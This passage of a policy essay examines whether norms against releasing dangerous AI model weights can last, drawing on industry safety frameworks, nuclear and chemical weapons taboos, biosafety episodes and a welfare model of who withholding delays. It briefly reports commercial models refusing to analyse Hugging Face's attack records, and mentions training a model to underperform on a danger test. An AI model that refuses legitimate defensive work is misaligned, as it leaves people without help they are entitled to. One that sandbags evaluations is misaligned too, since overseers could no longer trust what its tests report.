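In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that each would publish a framework describing the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, how it would keep its models below that level, and what it would do if it failed. In the extreme case, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all. The number of companies later rose to 20.

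That last promise comes close to the restraint norm, and it covers hosted models as well as open weights. The signatories included Meta, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, all of which published weights. Their support is better evidence of a norm than support from companies that sell access to closed models, because companies that publish weights had more to lose by signing.

Letting each company choose its own threshold weakens the commitment, because two signatories could make opposite decisions about releasing identical weights without either breaking it. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but they did not give anyone else the power to make that assessment.

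Companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve had made the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia and the start-up Magic joined only after the summit. They made up 60% of the eventual 20 signatories, well above the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. But neither Mistral nor Zhipu was among the twelve, so the companies that had published frameworks were mostly ones that kept their best models closed.

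### Meta's framework

Meta was the main exception. It published its first framework, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, just before the deadline. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta started from specific disasters, such as an attack that breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and then asked how much a model would contribute to each.

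| Risk | What the model does | What Meta promised |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant help towards the disaster | Release with suitable safeguards |
| High | Gives significant help, but not enough to carry it out | No release until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | Would uniquely enable someone to carry it out | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |

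Meta's thresholds refer to disasters, but the word "uniquely" makes the highest one depend partly on what competitors have released. If a rival has already published a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model no longer enables it uniquely. Meta would still have to argue about a specific disaster, whereas DeepSeek's policy lets it lower a model's level by comparing test scores.

By 2026 Meta's rules were called the Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and the company's board had the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. The board is further removed from the product managers than DeepSeek's staff committee is, but it is not very independent, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholders' votes and can decide who sits on it.

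A framework has the most influence when a company cites it as the reason for withholding a model. So far, Meta has cited its thresholds mainly as a reason to release a model, Muse Spark Open. It attributed its decision to keep Muse Wonder closed to general practice.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had given a clearer example of restraint in April 2026, although it did not involve publishing weights. It declined to sell general access even to the hosted version of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

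OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-2, but the delay was more useful this time because a software company that gets Mythos before criminals do can use it to find and repair flaws in its products.

Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting security flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was less clear. Anthropic therefore had a real danger to point to, even if publicity about a model too powerful to sell also helped its reputation.

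The restriction probably cost Anthropic some revenue, which makes it better evidence than a decision to keep weights private. It was also brief. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A developer that publishes weights cannot make that compromise, because users can remove the safeguards.

Under DeepSeek's policy, a downloadable model as good at hacking as Mythos would have been L3 in April. It would have become L2 once closed rivals had passed it, and L1 once somebody had published a better model. Only the policy's red lines could keep the weights private for longer.

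### Which norm each one supports

The restraint norm, the rule that developers should test before release and the rule that the best models stay closed appear in different combinations.

| Text or decision | Withhold dangerous weights | Test before release | Keep the most capable models closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Weak support, since companies need only consider the risks | Yes | No |
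| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, but each company defines the danger | Yes | No |
| Meta's framework, 2025 version | Yes, at high and critical risk | Yes | No, though Meta later did so in practice |
| Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, 2026 | Indirectly, by limiting a hosted model because of danger | Yes, since it acted on the model's measured abilities | Consistent with it, but Anthropic's reason was hacking |
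| DeepSeek's policy, 2026 | Yes, through the red lines | Yes, including tests without guardrails | Partly, since L3 models stay closed unless DeepSeek can show a safety margin |

Testing has the broadest support, which is unsurprising because it is the least burdensome condition. The restraint norm became more explicit between 2023 and 2026, but even DeepSeek and Meta left the final judgement about danger to people inside each company.

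### Where the rules came from

DeepSeek's wording strongly suggests the influence of regulation. Companies can follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. The code names the same four systemic risks as DeepSeek, except that it groups radiological and nuclear weapons with chemical and biological ones. Both texts define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, then list almost the same behaviours in the same order. DeepSeek's drafters had very probably read the European code or something based on it.

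The Chinese government had also given DeepSeek reasons to write such a policy. Since December 2023, Chinese rules on research ethics have required organisations doing sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee of at least seven people, and DeepSeek's committee has the same minimum size. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* reports that he also called for more awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. A company that promises to keep publishing weights, except dangerous ones, satisfies both requests.

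Some evidence suggests that companies were also influencing each other. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese companies' safety promises as converging with Western ones, after 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments in December 2024. Guancha adds that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced plans to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. OpenAI described its controls on 18 November 2026, and on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive called for limits on the pace of AI development. DeepSeek's summary came three days later, but it was probably not a reaction to Anthropic, because a company could hardly have drafted twelve pages of rules and set up a committee in that time.

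The earlier promises are a reason for caution, because signing one did not make DeepSeek act as if the norm bound it. In December 2024 DeepSeek signed a promise that covered safety testing, but a month later it published R1 with a technical paper that did not assess misuse.

Much of the new policy may also describe what DeepSeek was going to do anyway. If DeepSeek's next model is weaker in all four risk areas than the best open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, it will be L1 and DeepSeek can publish it much as before. OpenAI made a similar comparison with other open models before it published gpt-oss, so that part of the policy is not new either.

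Existing practice does not explain L3. DeepSeek built its reputation on publishing its best work, and some developers took the policy as a sign that it would stop. DeepSeek risked that reaction to announce that a model could be too dangerous to publish. The wording may come from regulators and the lower levels from common practice, but a major publisher of open weights has now stated the restraint norm as a condition on its own releases. This is modest evidence that the norm is spreading, at least in what companies say.

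The rule is only days old, so nobody knows yet whether DeepSeek will follow it. Liu doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own safety promises when these conflict with commercial interests. The first real test will come when DeepSeek has a model that reaches L3 in one area, its rivals are about to publish, and the committee cannot find a margin of safety. Even that test may be inconclusive because the summary has been removed. If critics quote a saved copy, DeepSeek could answer that the text was a draft or that it has since changed the rules.

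## Keeping a norm: what makes restraint last

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while DeepSeek's rules for withholding dangerous weights disappeared from its website within about a day. Scholars of war and arms control have studied why some restraints last for generations and others are abandoned at the first temptation, and most of their explanations also apply to AI developers.

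### Measuring a norm's strength

In *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro (1997) judged norms by three measures. *Specificity* is how clearly a norm defines what it forbids. *Durability* is how long it has been in force and how well it has survived challenges. *Concordance* is how widely governments accept it in their diplomacy and treaties.

Legro then compared these measures with what governments did in the Second World War and found that the strongest norms did not always restrain them most. In 1936 Germany accepted clear rules against sinking merchant ships without warning, but its submarines were doing so within months of the war starting. The rules about bombing cities were much vaguer, yet Britain and Germany avoided bombing each other's cities for most of the war's first year. Legro found that the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled view of how to fight, explained this behavior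 better than the strength of the norm did. By the same reasoning, a laboratory whose staff think their job is to publish may ignore even a well-drafted rule.

Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, recommend looking at the beliefs, public statements and actions of both those a norm mainly addresses and others it affects. For model weights, those others would include cloud companies and hosting sites.

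Several mechanisms keep people complying with a norm. Stigma damages the reputation of violators, and monitoring exposes what they did. Other people can impose sanctions, which the law can make formal. Professional training teaches newcomers what to do before they face a decision. People may also comply because it suits them.

### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that the non-use of nuclear weapons is partly due to a belief that using them is wrong. She points out that the usual explanation, fear of retaliation, cannot explain why the United States held back in Vietnam or in the 1991 Gulf War, when its enemies had no nuclear weapons.

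Her evidence is a gradual change in who had to justify themselves. In 1945 the few American officials who doubted that the bomb should be used had to defend their view. By 1950 a State Department official was warning that an atomic attack would turn world opinion against the United States even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombs. In 1965 the weapons scientist Samuel Cohen described some unusual designs to officials, including one in which the nuclear explosion would take place inside the United States, and the officials rejected them all. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush privately decided against nuclear retaliation even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

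Richard Nixon probably did not share the taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his advisers drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after large anti-war protests. Tannenwald concludes that other people's abhorrence of nuclear weapons constrained him. A norm can therefore restrain a leader who doesn't believe in it if he depends on people who do.

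The taboo is also very specific, covering all nuclear weapons, however small. During the Gulf War, some commentators argued that small nuclear weapons could kill fewer people than the conventional bombing needed to win. The taboo survived, but it had a side effect that Tannenwald calls *permissive*. Because people were watching for nuclear weapons, they paid less attention to other kinds of destruction, such as the bombing of Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths. A norm about model weights could similarly distract people from harm caused by hosted models.

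The taboo may be weaker than Tannenwald suggests. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judged their use mainly by its military value. Presidents make the decision, but Tannenwald counts public opinion among the things that restrained them, so this finding weakens her case. In a later article, she wrote that a rationalist might explain non-use as a convention that benefits the nuclear powers because nobody can defend against these weapons.

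### Chemical weapons

In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), the political scientist Richard Price rejects the idea that gas is so cruel or useless that armies would have given it up even without a taboo. He traces the taboo partly to an 1899 declaration in which governments renounced shells designed to spread poisonous gas. Armies did not yet use such shells, so governments gave up little, but the declaration set gas apart from other weapons.

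The promise failed in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine at Ypres. Because they used cylinders, Germany could argue that the ban on gas shells did not apply. By the end of the war, gas had killed about 90,000 people. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

In the Second World War the major powers stockpiled poison gas but did not use it on each other's armies in Europe. Italy had used it in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. This suggests that fear of retaliation mattered as well as stigma.

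Iraq repeatedly broke the ban on chemical weapons in the 1980s, using them against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens, and faced little punishment. But governments later agreed on a stronger treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It bans possession too, and inspectors check that members comply. Syria's government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013, then joined the convention under threat of American air strikes and handed over the stocks it had declared. Investigators blamed it for later attacks, which it denied carrying out. The ban survived because most governments still condemned violations and could destroy weapons that had not yet been used.

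### Two restraints among biologists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. No scientist is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions that matched the security of the laboratory to the estimated danger of the experiment.

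The moratorium lasted only seven months, but the restraint continued after it ended. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants. When the physician Martin Cline tried a genetic treatment on patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, he lost some of his funding. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than feared. Scientists had good reason to cooperate, since they gave up only a few months and hoped to avoid stricter laws.

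The dispute over H5N1 bird flu went differently. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in the United States altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the teams publish their findings without the details needed to repeat the work. But nobody had a system for giving those details to the health officials and researchers who needed them. An expert meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers. Both papers came out in full that spring and summer.

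The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper to an American journal. He applied under protest, and the government granted it. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause the experiments for 60 days, and they kept to the pause for about a year.

| Factor | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
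| Specificity | High, any use in war | High, any poisonous chemical used as a weapon | High, a short list of experiments | Low, no agreed test for which details were too dangerous |
| Durability | Since 1945 | Since 1925, with serious breaches | Seven months, then graded rules | About three months |
| Concordance | Wide, though nuclear powers keep their arsenals | Nearly universal treaty | Wide among the scientists concerned | Split between security advisers and many flu researchers |
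| Stigma | Strong | Strong | Some, within the profession | Weak |
| Monitoring | Everyone would notice | Inspections since 1997 | Funders and local committees from 1976 | Journals and advisers saw the papers first |
| Sanctions | Isolation, sometimes retaliation | Uneven | Loss of grants from 1976 | None for publishing |
| Law | No general ban that binds the nuclear powers | Bans on use and possession | None at first | Dutch export licence |
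| Training | Military command and doctrine | Military manuals | Laboratory safety rules | Taught scientists to publish their methods |
| Fit with interests | Good when other weapons will do | Good when enemies can retaliate | Good, since the delay was short | Poor, since authors and health agencies wanted the details out |
| Outcome | Held | Broken and repaired | Became regulation | Abandoned |

### Why weights are a hard case

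Monitoring is the one factor that clearly favours restraint in releasing weights. Inspectors have to search for hidden stocks of nerve gas, while a developer that publishes weights usually announces it. (A leak, or a private gift of the weights to an ally, would be harder to detect.)

Agreeing on which weights are dangerous is much harder than recognising a nuclear explosion. *Beyond the Binary* compares two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, from the National Academies of Sciences and the RAND Corporation. Both found that people would still need considerable expertise to make such a weapon with AI. But the National Academies studied specialised biological design tools and was fairly reassuring, while RAND studied general-purpose models and warned that they were close to expert level. A developer deciding whether to release weights could cite either report in good faith.

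A developer that breaks the norm also bears little of the harm. A general who orders a gas attack may expose his own troops to gas in retaliation. But if a company publishes a model that later helps criminals, the victims are probably strangers, and the company has already gained its users.

The most serious difference is that publishing weights is permanent. The chemical weapons ban recovered from Iraq's attacks, and inspectors could destroy Syria's declared stocks. Even if a norm against releasing weights recovered from a violation, nobody could recall the published weights, so the durability that Legro measured is less useful here.

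Of the four cases, the H5N1 dispute is the most similar to releasing model weights. In both, the dangerous thing is information, the profession rewards people for sharing it, and outside advisers can object but can't stop them. The recombinant DNA moratorium had a major funder that could make restraint a condition of its grants, and advocates of restraint in AI have had no such funder.

### What could support restraint

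Measurable thresholds would help with the disagreement over danger. If developers agreed on a hacking test and a maximum score before training their next models, none could adjust the standard to suit its own results. The maximum would have to be fixed, unlike DeepSeek's relative thresholds. But a test can become too easy, or a developer can train a model to underperform on it. Even a perfect test would measure only what a model can do, not how many criminals could already get similar help elsewhere or how quickly defenders could respond.

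Another weakness is that companies judge their own products, which outside evaluation addresses. *Beyond the Binary* recommends that government AI safety institutes help set thresholds and testing methods. It suggests learning from the chemical weapons inspectorate, whose scientific advisers regularly assess whether new chemistry affects the treaty. But the safety institutes have different priorities. For example, Britain's has concentrated on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications.

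Companies could also evaluate each other. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw on aviation and nuclear power, where industry groups have been key to improving safety. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong common interest in safety because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. AI developers have a similar interest if they expect one disaster to bring strict regulation for everyone, but a company that expects to sell more when its rivals are slowed down has less reason to help them. An evaluator without legal powers can also only give advice, as the biosecurity board did over H5N1.

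Hosting platforms can slow the spread of a model after its release. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that its creator had trained on posts from an offensive message board. Such decisions impose a small sanction and show disapproval. But *Can open weight models ever be safe?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that Hugging Face also carries thousands of versions of open-weight models whose safeguards users have deliberately removed. A developer can also avoid platforms, as Mistral did in 2023 when it posted a file-sharing link to its first model.

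Cloud companies may have more influence over the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most users would have to rent computers. A cloud company that refused to run a dangerous model would keep it from many casual users, though not from governments, rich criminals or anyone content with a smaller version.

Liability would make developers pay for more of the harm. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a study of when releasing weights benefits society, Commey (2026) models a developer's payoff as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm it has to bear. Suppose publishing a model would earn a developer an extra $100 million and cause $1 billion in expected harm. If χ is 5%, the developer counts $50 million of the harm and publishes. If liability raises χ to 20%, it counts $200 million and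 withholds.

Courts may struggle to raise χ that far. A victim would have to show that a particular model contributed to an attack, and a small developer could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe. The European Union's revised product liability directive covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Judges may have to decide whether giving away weights to promote other products counts as commercial activity.

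### The EU's limits on its open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act turns some of these expectations into law. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build on their models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these two duties but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk, which would include a frontier release. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

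The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply six by the parameters in use at any one time and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The results are awkward for a rule about danger:

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the threshold |
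|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |

R1 was better than Llama at mathematics and programming, but only Llama is clearly above the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its abilities and number of users, but this isn't automatic.

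The Act therefore supports restraint with monitoring, sanctions and a legal basis, but it does not forbid anyone to publish dangerous weights. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. This works for a hosted service but cannot remove copies on other people's computers, so for open weights the law is most useful before release.

### An agreement between the United States and China

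A law in Europe or California cannot bind a developer that has no business there, and most of the leading open-weight models come from China. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would cover nearly all the companies able to train the most capable models. It could begin with weights that neither government wants terrorists to have, such as those that would help a novice make a biological weapon. Each side could see whether the other's companies had published such a model, but could not tell if they had tested it honestly.

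Both governments would have to change their policies. According to Commey, the American documents published up to July 2026 promote open-weight models at home and restrict advanced chips for rivals, while China encourages open-source communities across borders. Neither approach controls publication. American chip controls may slow the training of China's next models, but they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules for public AI services don't let it recall copies held abroad.

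Trade makes agreement harder. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "open source is not open season on American IP", and says the warning treats Chinese models as a dumping problem. If the same government proposed restraint, Chinese officials might suspect it of trying to protect American sales. An agreement would also leave out developers in other countries, who might catch up within a few years, and it would do nothing about theft.

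### The case against lasting restraint

Lasting restraint would give a great deal of power to the few companies that keep the strongest models. They could spy on their users, censor them, refuse to serve some of them or suddenly withdraw a model that others rely on. Commey adds that a laboratory may restrict access more than is good for society if it profits from doing so and does not bear the harm to the defenders it shuts out. A norm of praising such companies as responsible would make this harder to notice.

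Truth on the Market makes a related argument about competition. Companies often give away one product to increase demand for another that they sell. If customers leave an expensive model for a free one, they have decided that the better model isn't worth the extra money, and nobody should protect its developer from that decision. This is a good answer to the worry that free models will discourage investment, but it doesn't address misuse, which harms people who aren't customers.

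Restraint can also shut out defenders, as Hugging Face found after the attack on its systems in 2026. Commercial models refused to analyse its records of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. A single incident does not show how often such refusals happen. Commey suggests two remedies that do not require publishing weights: emergency access for identified responders, and a vetted model they can run themselves.

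Withholding model weights may bring little benefit if similar models are already available. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that, in its cybersecurity tests, the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months in 2025. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

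Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues against an immediate ban because open models trail closed ones by about six months. If open models were going to become dangerous, closed ones would get there first, and their developers would have half a year to warn everyone and prepare. The author doubts that open weights can last in the long run, but would rather wait for that to become clear than spend political effort on a ban now. Like Zuckerberg's argument that the authorities can stay ahead of criminals, this one works better for software than for diseases. It also assumes that the closed developers recognise the danger and warn people.

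### A model of who is delayed

Commey's paper makes the most precise case against restraint, arguing that withholding weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar model. A foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, while a small hospital's security team has to wait.

The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers who will use only what is easy to get, and defenders. It assumes that adversaries and defenders find a substitute at random times and at constant rates. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it is still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone at once, so the expected capability that publication adds for a group, compared with withholding, is

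ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With Commey's illustrative figures, the results after one year are:

| Group | Rate (λ) | Average wait | Chance of still waiting | Usefulness (q) | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.95 | 0.47 |

Publication helps the defenders slightly more because a larger share of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway, even though the model is more useful to the adversaries. If those shares were reversed, publication would help the adversaries more. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so they gain nearly the full value of the model.

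Commey compares four policies by adding up each year's benefits minus its harms, counting later years for less, and subtracting a one-off penalty because published weights cannot be recalled. Commey ranks the policies under baseline assumptions, and also tests 2,048 combinations of assumptions and records which policy comes out best in each.

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
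|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, publication later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access, no publication | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the range Commey chose for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, controlled access wins in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as immediate publication with safeguards. It also does much better when opportunistic misuse is severe, winning in 38.2% of combinations in the highest quarter of the misuse range, compared with 2.5% in the lowest.

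Giving defenders the model first helps only if they finish their work before adversaries find a substitute. In the baseline, the best delay is 1.72 years, and defenders have a 72% chance of finishing in time during it. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Anthropic's Project Glasswing therefore depended on how fast its members could repair their software as well as on how long they had.

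The model covers one laboratory's decision and holds other developers' behaviour fixed, so it is of limited use for assessing a norm. People find substitutes partly through other developers' releases, which a restraint norm would reduce. Suppose that these releases contribute 0.6 per year to the rate at which each group finds substitutes. If every developer withheld its weights, the average wait would rise from about one year to nearly three for adversaries, and from 1.4 years to ten for defenders. A successful norm would thus delay adversaries far more than one company can, but it would also make it more important to give defenders access some other way.

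### The reply from supporters of tiered release

*Beyond the Binary* appeared a year before Commey's paper, but its proposals address several parts of Commey's argument. It recommends publishing most models and restricting only those that exceed a safety threshold. Credentialed researchers could still apply to download some restricted models, as they do for sensitive medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with a model in a *sandbox*, a closed environment that prevents them from copying the weights. Both methods would reach more defenders than ordinary controlled access, which is less than a fifth as broad as publication under Commey's baseline assumptions.

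Supporters of tiers can also question how well safeguards work after publication. Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though experts can remove them. Nobody has measured this figure, and the Centre for Future Generations describes thousands of versions without safeguards that casual users could download. If the safeguards deterred nobody, the baseline score for immediate publication with safeguards would fall from −1.112 to about −2.21, and controlled access would become the best of the four policies.

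Their other reply concerns timing. *Beyond the Binary* warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that releases are safe, because the models are still improving. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it cannot undo a release. This is a good reason to wait when new evidence is likely to arrive soon, but a weaker reason to wait indefinitely, because defenders and researchers also lose something with each year of waiting.

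Tiers have their own problems. Someone has to decide who counts as a credentialed researcher, and a researcher who is given access may leak the weights, as happened with LLaMA. Technical protections that would survive retraining are at an early stage. *Beyond the Binary* also accepts that some models may eventually be too capable for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

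A norm this demanding will need a way to revise its demands, or it may lose support as the whaling ban did. Commey proposes that developers write down what would reopen each release decision, such as the publication of a similar foreign model, a large fall in running costs, or defenders' failure to deploy the protections they promised. The biologists of 1974 did something similar on a larger scale by asking for a conference along with the pause, so that everyone who stopped work knew when they would next discuss starting again.
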